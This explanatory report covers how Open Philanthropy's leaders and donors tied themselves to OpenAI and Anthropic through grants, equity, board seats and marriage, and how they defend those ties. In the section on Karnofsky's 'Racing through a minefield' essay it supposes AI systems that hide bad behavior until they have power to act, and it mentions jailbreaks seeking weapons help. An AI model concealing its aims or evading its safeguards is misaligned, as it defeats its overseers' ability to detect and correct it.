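# How the Leaders of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures Defend Their Ties to AI Labs

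## The people, the money and the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organization that compares charitable causes, advises wealthy donors and recommends grants. Since 2015 it has supported work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. During the same period, its leaders and donors formed close ties to two of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They gave money to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, married one of Anthropic's founders and later took a job at the company. Critics say that people who fund AI safety should not be this close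 to the companies whose products worry them. Moskovitz, Karnofsky and their colleagues reply that these ties were a way to make the companies safer.

### Who the people are

Moskovitz made a fortune at Facebook and then co-founded Asana, a software company. According to Open Philanthropy's biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*, he ran Asana until 2025 and sits on Open Philanthropy's board. Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and have committed to spending most of their wealth within their lifetimes.

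Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that she had cared most about global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI risk only gradually. She attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and to her trust in the colleagues closest to it.

Karnofsky was for years the most important of those colleagues. He co-founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and started the project there that became Open Philanthropy. He was Open Philanthropy's executive director and later its chief executive and co-chief executive, and he helped run it until July 2023. When he left the staff in 2024, Open Philanthropy credited him with leading it to focus much more on global catastrophic risks, which include those from AI. Moskovitz evidently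 wrote a grateful comment under Karnofsky's farewell post (the writer refers to "Cari and I"), saying that other advisers would probably never have mentioned AI to the couple.

Alexander Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving and made the decision to rename it.

### How the money moves

Good Ventures has no staff. Open Philanthropy's employees investigate possible grants and write up the case for the ones they recommend, and Moskovitz and Tuna then provide the money. This is why the grant pages of the time use the word "recommended" for Open Philanthropy's role. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the team worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history.

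The donors have final authority, but in practice they rely heavily on the staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the approach is to hire grantmakers with deep expertise and trust their judgment. A staff member's personal conflict of interest therefore matters even though the money is the donors'.

Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give at more than $4 billion, and by the time of Tuna's interview the couple had given more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. Other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, and this growth was the main reason Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The organization had also come to find "Open" a poor fit. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but by its own account it stopped as it grew.

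The couple's money reached AI labs in two ways, through grants and through investment. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, received a donation on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The money for Anthropic bought equity (ownership shares), and the company listed the investor as Moskovitz, not Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy. Unlike a donor, an investor gains financially when the recipient prospers, and Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic came to be worth billions of dollars.

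### The ties in order of date

- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years, and with it a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Good Ventures lists the grant on the same terms. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both housemates were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

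- August 2017: Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married. The month comes from a secondary source, Kris Yotam's wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, which reproduces a Wikipedia article. Karnofsky has written about the marriage himself, so only the date rests on the wiki.

- Early 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the Amodei siblings, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Dario Amodei became chief executive and Daniela Amodei president. Karnofsky's term on OpenAI's board ended the same year, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

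- 28 May 2021: Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a "Series A" of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and Moskovitz was among the investors. Anthropic did not break the total down by investor. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, someone who attends board meetings without a vote, as the New York Times reported in an article that Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes at length. When that role began and ended is unclear.

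- April 2024: Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, as a visiting scholar. In the farewell post, Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, gave his marriage to "the President of a major AI company" as part of the reason. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board.

- May 2024: Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, gave up a seat on Anthropic's board. The company reported this in Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* and explained that Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The other directors before Kreps arrived were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, so Muehlhauser had held one seat in four. The announcement carries no date for his joining. Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose entries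 an AI model checks, dates the announcement to 29 May 2024.

- January 2025: Karnofsky joined Anthropic as a "member of technical staff". The company had not announced the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman the next month. He works on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the published statement of which AI capabilities would call for which protections before the company goes further. His biography at Harvard, Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, describes the job in the same way.

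- November 2025: Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and came to lead its research on the beliefs behind its AI spending, moved to Anthropic. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described the new job as helping to design the character of Claude and the document that sets it out.

- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record, as both CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported. Accounts of its market value at the end of that day differ widely: Cameron has $1.27 trillion and Nolan about $1.76 trillion. Moskovitz and Tuna had by then moved their stake into a nonprofit.

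Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took no part in Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in 2021, although people often list him with Moskovitz and Tallinn as one of the company's first backers. He led the next round, a $580 million Series B in 2022. Anthropic's named investors in that round included several of his FTX associates but not Moskovitz. FTX put in about $500 million, roughly four times the whole of the first round. After the exchange collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers. Listing Bankman-Fried among the first backers makes him and Moskovitz look like partners in a single deal, when they invested about a year apart.

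Mathews and Goldman also make the smaller mistake of dating Open Philanthropy's founding to 2017. The project took that name in 2014 and was funding AI safety by 2015, so the OpenAI grant was not among its first acts.

The ties to OpenAI faded as those to Anthropic grew. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board by the end of 2021, and the Times reported that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. By early 2024, Open Philanthropy had three ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, its co-founder and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz, its main donor, owned Anthropic shares, and Muehlhauser, an employee, sat on Anthropic's board. That spring, Karnofsky left for Carnegie and Muehlhauser stepped down from the board within about a month of each other.

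The *Coefficient Giving* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia in March 2026, still lists Karnofsky on the grantmaker's board, more than a year after he started work at Anthropic. If the list was current, an Anthropic employee was then helping to oversee one of the largest funders of AI safety. A copied encyclopedia entry is weak evidence, but it fits with Karnofsky's statement in 2024 that he would remain on the board "at least for the time being".

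Some of the closeness comes from a shared community rather than a particular event. Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Moskovitz and Karnofsky have long been among the movement's best-known figures. In a field this small, some hiring between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic would be likely even if nobody had married or invested, so a move like Carlsmith's is weaker evidence of a special relationship than a board seat or a shareholding.

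### What the critics allege

Critics charge that these ties did harm, or may have. Money, board service and the reputation of a safety funder may have helped the labs grow and so sped up the development of the technology that the funder fears. Marriage, friendship and shareholdings may have biased grants and advice in the labs' favor, and may have made funders slow to criticize companies in which they had a stake. The complaint about reputation arose soon after the OpenAI grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI had little need of the money and mainly gained Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. (It comes to less than one percent of what the organization has directed since, so it was large relative to the AI field, not to the organization's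 budget.) People with ties to Anthropic take parts of the charge seriously too. Carlsmith, explaining his decision to work there, granted that AI companies may worsen a race and shorten the time left to prepare, and that owning a company's shares can make a person less willing to push for things that would hurt it commercially. He still judged Anthropic a net good, though with less confidence than he would have liked. Others have since become much harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

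The evidence on whether the ties sped up AI or made it safer is mostly argument and participants' recollections, and the answer depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without the grant, the board members or the investment. The evidence on personal bias consists of records of disclosures, resignations and recusals (stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest). These records can show that people saw a conflict and acted on it, but not what they were thinking. The most concrete evidence is what Moskovitz and Tuna did with the Anthropic shares and the grant money, but even that is incomplete. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to tell the Times which nonprofit now holds the shares.

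## The argument that working with AI labs makes AI safer

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI. It wrote that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Moskovitz and Karnofsky have defended their ties to AI labs on similar grounds ever since. They think somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, and that it helps to have cautious people among those who decide how to build it.

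### What Open Philanthropy expected from OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any group in industry that was trying to build "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google, best fit this description. It expected safety research inside such a lab to look more respectable to other scientists and to create careers for people who wanted to do it. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organizations that only studied the risks.

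Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. OpenAI had launched with the aim of spreading AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could backfire if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement that remained, though it expected new ones.

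The guess about OpenAI's importance held up well, but that does not show that the grant was wise, because a funder can do more harm by speeding up a lab that matters more. It is harder to check whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. The first question on its list was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". When people later asked what the grant had achieved, Moskovitz reread old messages and talked to Karnofsky, but neither man cited a finished review.

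### Whether OpenAI needed the money

In the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, on a discussion site for effective altruists, Moskovitz wrote that he thought the question wrongly assumed Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He gave "effectively 0% of the probability mass" to OpenAI not starting up without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019, or that its first funders might have given more. He hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating" and doubted that the grant had added to it.

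He is right about OpenAI's start. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show that it spent $11.2 million in 2016, before the grant. But this doesn't answer a stronger version of the complaint, which a commenter made in the thread. OpenAI may have needed some success before Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and the $30 million may have helped it get there before its money ran out.

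The filings show that the grant was a large part of OpenAI's early budget.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | (before the grant) |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | 19% |

If OpenAI had spent just as much without the grant and nobody had replaced it, it would have ended 2017 about $2.9 million in the red and 2018 about $17.8 million, assuming the grant was paid on the announced schedule. It would have had to find other donors, bring in investors or cut back fairly soon.

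Moskovitz replied that this would not have been so hard. OpenAI needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, he said, and could have done so with a much less impressive model than it would take to raise $1 billion. It could also, in theory, have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders, including Elon Musk, had pledged. The commenter answered that frontier research depends on luck as well as money, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw with a 1 percent chance of a winner each time. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors pay for a good story and smaller milestones.

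The urn still helps show what the two were disagreeing about. The chance of at least one winner in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, an extra 30 raise its chance from 63 to 73 percent. If it could afford 1,000, the extra 30 make almost no difference. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the effect of the extra draws depends on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could actually have used.

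Other donors seem to have given OpenAI much less than the $1 billion pledged. Contributions to its nonprofit from 2016 through 2019 add up to $130.5 million. If all of Open Philanthropy's grant arrived in that time, everyone else gave about $100 million, a tenth of the pledge. Musk left the board in February 2018. According to a Chinese summary in 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Kevin Roose of The Atlantic has reported that Musk was already pulling out in 2017 and that OpenAI urgently needed funds. In Roose's account, two of OpenAI's leaders discussed auctioning rights to its future technology to governments. (OpenAI says that it never considered selling such technology to any country.) However, insiders could sometimes provide as much money as the grant did in a year. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's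 early assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, now its chief executive.

The grant probably let OpenAI put off raising money from investors, and Moskovitz accepts that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money earlier. Nobody can say with much confidence whether turning to investors a year or two sooner would have made OpenAI move faster or slower.

### What the board seat achieved

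Moskovitz was much vaguer about the benefits. He wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but he named no decision that came out differently as a result. He was unsure what he could legally share, and added that any one director's effect is hard to establish. That is fair, but this is the weakest part of the defense, and it matters most because the board seat was the main reason for the grant.

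Moskovitz also thought that OpenAI had given up little by granting the seat. He recalled Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?" This makes the deal look friendly, but a seat that a company gives away easily may not carry much power. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Moskovitz, writing about scandals in general, cited the episode as evidence that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a smoking gun.

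Karnofsky has defended the grant in similar terms. The EA Forum thread *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* reproduces his answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress, other things equal, is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force, calling the matter "highly debatable", and guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He treated the grant as a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he compares the grant with others, so it isn't reliable evidence of his final verdict.

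Forum users who debated the grant in the same thread disagreed more about the size of its effects than about their direction. One thought it would be an excellent trade if the grant sped up the race by 0.001 percent and made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. Another leaned toward thinking that a speed-up of 0.1 percent would outweigh the same gain. The first user also thought the money mattered far less than the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI, who might have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The user thought most of them would have gone without the grant. These figures are guesses, but if the one about people is even roughly right, the reputation Open Philanthropy lent to OpenAI deserves more attention than the $30 million.

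### Karnofsky's case for a careful lab

After leaving OpenAI's board, Karnofsky set out a more general argument in a series of essays. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) assumes that AI that can automate scientific research may arrive this century, and that such systems may develop dangerous aims of their own. It also assumes that developers may be unable to tell, because training a system out of bad behavior might only teach it to hide that behavior until it has the power to act.

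A company close to building such a system could cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but if it waited, somebody less careful could cause one instead. Karnofsky hopes that "cautious" developers will together stay strong enough to contain the "incautious" ones. If the cautious developers dropped out, the incautious ones would end up with the most powerful systems.

He thinks a careful lab near the front of AI development could put more work into alignment than the market rewards, look for dangers in its own systems and show them to others, and keep its most dangerous knowledge away from thieves and reckless competitors. It could also promise not to release a system that fails a safety test, which would put mild pressure on newer companies to promise the same and might later give governments a rule to adopt. Once it had powerful AI it could trust, it could use that AI to speed up safety research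 and to find and fix security holes before others exploited them.

This argument requires the lab to keep up with its competitors. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that a careful company still has to raise money, recruit and build cutting-edge systems, so it must walk "a sort of tightrope" between success and caution. He conceded that the world would be better off if transformative AI took longer, and that a lab should generally put out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within ten years, when safety research and security were still at an early stage. Yet he accepted that a company might have a valid reason to speed things up if this made its own success more likely.

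In the minefield essay, Karnofsky warned that developers would find it easy to believe their own systems were safer than everyone else's. In the 2023 essay, where he disclosed his wife's shares in Anthropic, he described a useful check on that bias. When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, he often asks, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?"

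The balance depends on a few premises that Karnofsky argues for but cannot measure. Other companies must be likely to build the technology nearly as fast without the careful lab. The lab must be more careful than they are, and stay so when care becomes expensive. Its safety methods must also spread to competitors, or protect people from them, enough to make up for the competition it adds. How much a careful lab can achieve also depends on how hard alignment is, and he has said that for AI at around human level it could plausibly be trivial or "fiendishly hard".

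### Hoffman's objection

Benjamin Ross Hoffman had already attacked the first of these premises in a 2017 post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the research did lead there, a second strong lab would make an arms race with DeepMind more likely. On its own, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work, but with a close competitor it would be tempted to skip steps, and each lab would trust itself more than the other. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also help developers who cared less about safety. If the research did not lead toward superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups that worked directly on the long-term problem.

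OpenAI's later success makes the arms race the more serious worry. Several commenters on the post disputed it even then. Google Brain, Facebook's AI group, Microsoft and Baidu were also doing advanced research, and one commenter argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more than OpenAI to stir up competition in Asia. Hoffman allowed that he might have overrated DeepMind, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also singled out OpenAI and DeepMind. This is a good reply, because Open Philanthropy justified the grant by saying that OpenAI was one of very few places that mattered, and if so, making it stronger could well have affected the race. If the field was more crowded than that, the grant did less harm, but a seat at one lab was also worth less.

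### The change to Anthropic's scaling policy

Since joining Anthropic in January 2025, Karnofsky has had to apply his argument inside the company. Many readers had taken Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a promise to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching protections were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version that dropped this implied promise (Anthropic, 2026). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took "significant responsibility" for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025.

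Karnofsky's main reason was that he saw no way for Anthropic to put the next set of protections in place in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and readers generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves at that point. He argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would not help, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that it would not necessarily alarm governments. Anthropic had switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

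He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgment. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so staff were under great pressure to find that it had not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the same perverse incentive. In place of the implied pause, Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models, a roadmap of safety goals it thinks it can meet, and recommendations for the whole industry.

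The old policy produced the most concrete benefit that Karnofsky claims for a careful lab. Anthropic's models became harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. He believes this would not have happened without something very like the policy, because it took sustained work from many teams and the filters sometimes annoyed customers. This does fairly well on his own test, since a company interested only in sales would have had less reason to do it. Dropping the implied pause does worse, because both commercial interest and his safety argument support it. His reasons may still be sincere, but an outsider cannot learn much about Anthropic's motives from that decision.

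Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, but made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another commenter disagreed, citing two of Karnofsky's earlier works, *We're Not Ready* and *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

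Karnofsky wrote in February 2023 that companies' safety commitments should generally not be binding, and in 2026 he said that a pause by one company had never been a core goal. But in his minefield essay he also wrote that a company would find it hard to release a dangerous system after promising not to, and he treated such promises as a step toward regulation. In the same essay, he imagined two companies that would both love to slow down and might strike a deal. By 2026 he no longer saw the race as a coordination problem. If he is right about the competitors, there is more reason to want a careful lab in front, but much less reason to expect other labs to copy its restraint.

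He still thinks such a lab has plenty to do. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview from his time at Anthropic, he says that safety work, once mostly theory and persuasion, now offers many concrete projects that are ready to start. But he does not claim that voluntary policies can keep the risks low. He wrote that "We can't leave this up to the companies" is true, and that nothing in the new policy forces its reports to be any good.

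### The split between Anthropic and its former allies

By autumn 2026, some people whom Karnofsky's argument should have persuaded had turned against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit in September over safety concerns. Nolan reports that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company described its struggle to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

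Adler's remark is secondhand evidence of what other researchers think, and Adler did not work at Anthropic. Coxon did, and the former employees' firsthand accounts are better evidence of whether a careful lab stays careful as it succeeds. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. This reply restates the theory without showing that competitors have become safer. Karnofsky has lost some faith in one version of the theory. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their safety policies, and now hopes they will compete over the quality of what they publish and do.

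Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, took a position between the two camps, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The camps disagree largely about which alternatives to consider. Karnofsky compares Anthropic with the companies that would lead if it stopped, while the protesters want a rule that would bind all of them. Karnofsky has said that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he does not think one does in the present political climate. Moskovitz called in 2026 for the labs to slow down.

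## Personal conflicts of interest: disclosure, recusal and resignation

Karnofsky's case for careful labs rests on judgments about OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had personal reasons to think well of both. Open Philanthropy disclosed some of those reasons from the start. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

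### What the 2017 disclosure left out

Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships but did not explain what part they played in the decision. Elsewhere on the page, it wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also discussed the grant itself with its advisers. It did not name the advisers in either case. If they included Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI employees helped persuade a funder that their employer was one of the two most promising labs. They may well have been right, and few people understood the field in 2017, but advisers from outside both labs would have been a better check.

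Open Philanthropy counted the "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would make it easier to talk. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it went up. A critic on the EA Forum later noted that nothing in the account of the process suggests that Karnofsky or the two advisers kept any distance from the decision. The critic did not call the grant unprincipled, but thought that cases like this damage trust and make serious concerns harder to raise. Another user asked whether, in hindsight, anything had been wrong with the grant. Somebody may have stepped back without Open Philanthropy mentioning it, but full recusal is hard to imagine for Karnofsky, since he ran the organization and the grant put him on OpenAI's board.

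The conflict also grew after the page went up. Cox (2026), in *Dispatch from Anthropic*, writes that Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its vice president of safety and policy. Karnofsky, whose role on the board covered safety and governance, therefore came to help oversee the area his wife helped run. A disclosure from March 2017 could not have covered this, and by 2018 Open Philanthropy no longer routinely published such disclosures.

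### The rules on disclosure and recusal

Open Philanthropy made the change in August 2017. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons: the organization's thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant, including the one about OpenAI. Karnofsky married in the same month, but the change applied to everyone and left his own disclosure in place, so the timing is poor evidence that he was trying to hide anything.

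Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships to the people who approved grants. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it thought it would then miss some of its best opportunities. That is a reasonable worry in a small field. The privacy argument is also reasonable for friendships and romances, but it is weaker for a marriage to a well-known executive.

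Open Philanthropy later published a summary of a fuller conflict-of-interest policy. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults the leadership, and decides which conflicts need action. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the investigator to leave the investigation. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether anyone else could do the review.

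The summary's examples of lasting conflicts include a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but this ban does not itself stop them from holding such shares. The rules apply to "team members", and it is unclear whether that includes Moskovitz, who had the largest known financial stake and provided the money.

A commenter on the EA Forum complained that Open Philanthropy, unlike some other foundations, did not require staff with conflicts to remove themselves from decisions. The comment probably dates from between May 2021 and July 2023, because it mentions Anthropic's first funding round and refers to Karnofsky, who stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023, as chief executive. The policy summary is undated, but the disclosure policy already linked to a page about conflicts of interest by April 2024, so it is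 unclear whether the fuller rules came before or after the complaint. The rules address the complaint only in part, because they explicitly offer recusal as an option but do not automatically require it for any relationship, including marriage.

Outsiders can compare these rules with relationships that have become public in other ways. But the disclosure lists and the legal team's decisions are private, and the summary has no figures on how often staff recuse themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the rules whether Karnofsky stayed out of decisions that affected Anthropic while his wife ran it, or whether Muehlhauser did while he sat on its board.

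### Karnofsky's exchange with Adam Scholl

Karnofsky discussed his own conflict most openly when he left Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2024. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* explains that he was no longer much involved in making grants, but that people could easily think he was because he had overseen them for years. He called this confusion "a significant problem". He wanted to get away from the power that a funder has over the people around it. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were clearer, especially given his marriage.

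Adam Scholl, a commenter, replied the next day that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money personally if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling the equity.

Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife was not planning to divest, or give up, all of her equity. He gave three reasons:

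- The decision was hers, not his.
- The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was run.
- Full divestment would do little to reduce his conflict, real or perceived, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no".

He added that she might still sell or donate all of it one day. He said that he had a significant conflict "that isn't going away", and that people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he persistently tried to let the people he dealt with know this. He believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. He offered these points as reassurance but didn't expect them to satisfy everyone.

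Karnofsky's inability to sell his wife's shares for her does not change how much he stands to gain from them. Another commenter quoted an earlier disclosure in which he said he had a financial interest "in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse", which means his conflict extended to two of the leading labs.

The point about voting rights was fair in 2024, though it only counted against giving up all of the shares. It is much weaker now. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes a special "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on the company's profits. A separate company, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds that share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic through it indefinitely.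 Daniela Amodei could apparently now sell her ordinary shares without the founders losing their majority. She might even be able to keep the votes on shares she donated, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Karnofsky's claim that divestment would barely change his conflict is harder to accept, because his wife's equity is now so large. He is right that he would still care about her company, reputation and job without it. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million shares, which comes to $19.9 billion at the offering price of $83. Cox puts Daniela Amodei's fortune at more than $23 billion. If the share price fell a tenth below the offering price, she would lose about $2 billion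 on paper. Lichtenberg also reports that the co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, so charities would bear much of that loss rather than the couple. That makes the conflict less selfish, but people who plan to give their wealth away still have a reason to want the shares to do well.

Anthropic's own structure also suggests that financial interests matter separately from other loyalties. The company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of Anthropic's directors, and says it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The trust's designers evidently thought it worth removing this source of bias even if others remained.

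The statement about a pause is easy to verify, because Karnofsky had written the same thing before he moved to Carnegie. It is weaker as evidence that the equity does not influence him, because a worldwide pause was not up to him and supporting one in principle cost his family nothing. In 2026, when he had some say over whether Anthropic might have to pause by itself, he argued against it. These views are consistent, since he thinks a pause by one company would achieve little. But until governments step in, a person who supports only a worldwide pause will act much like a person who doesn't want a pause at all.

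His claim that his proposals would tend to lower the equity's value was plausible in 2024, when he was promoting a system in which companies would commit in advance to pause if their protections were not ready. In another reply to the same post, he repeated his view that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than companies' own rules. Such rules would probably cost Anthropic money, although they could also help it if they hurt less careful competitors more. His later work fits the claim less well, because dropping the implied pause from Anthropic's scaling policy removed something that might have slowed the company's growth, and investors would presumably have welcomed that.

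### What changed when he joined Anthropic

Karnofsky had told Scholl that his new role would give him no authority over grants or other significant resources, apart from his own time and his ability to analyze and argue. Readers could then judge his arguments on their merits. This defense applied for about eight months, until he joined Anthropic, where he works on the scaling policy and outsiders don't hear most of the arguments he makes. His influence over the value of his wife's shares also became much more direct.

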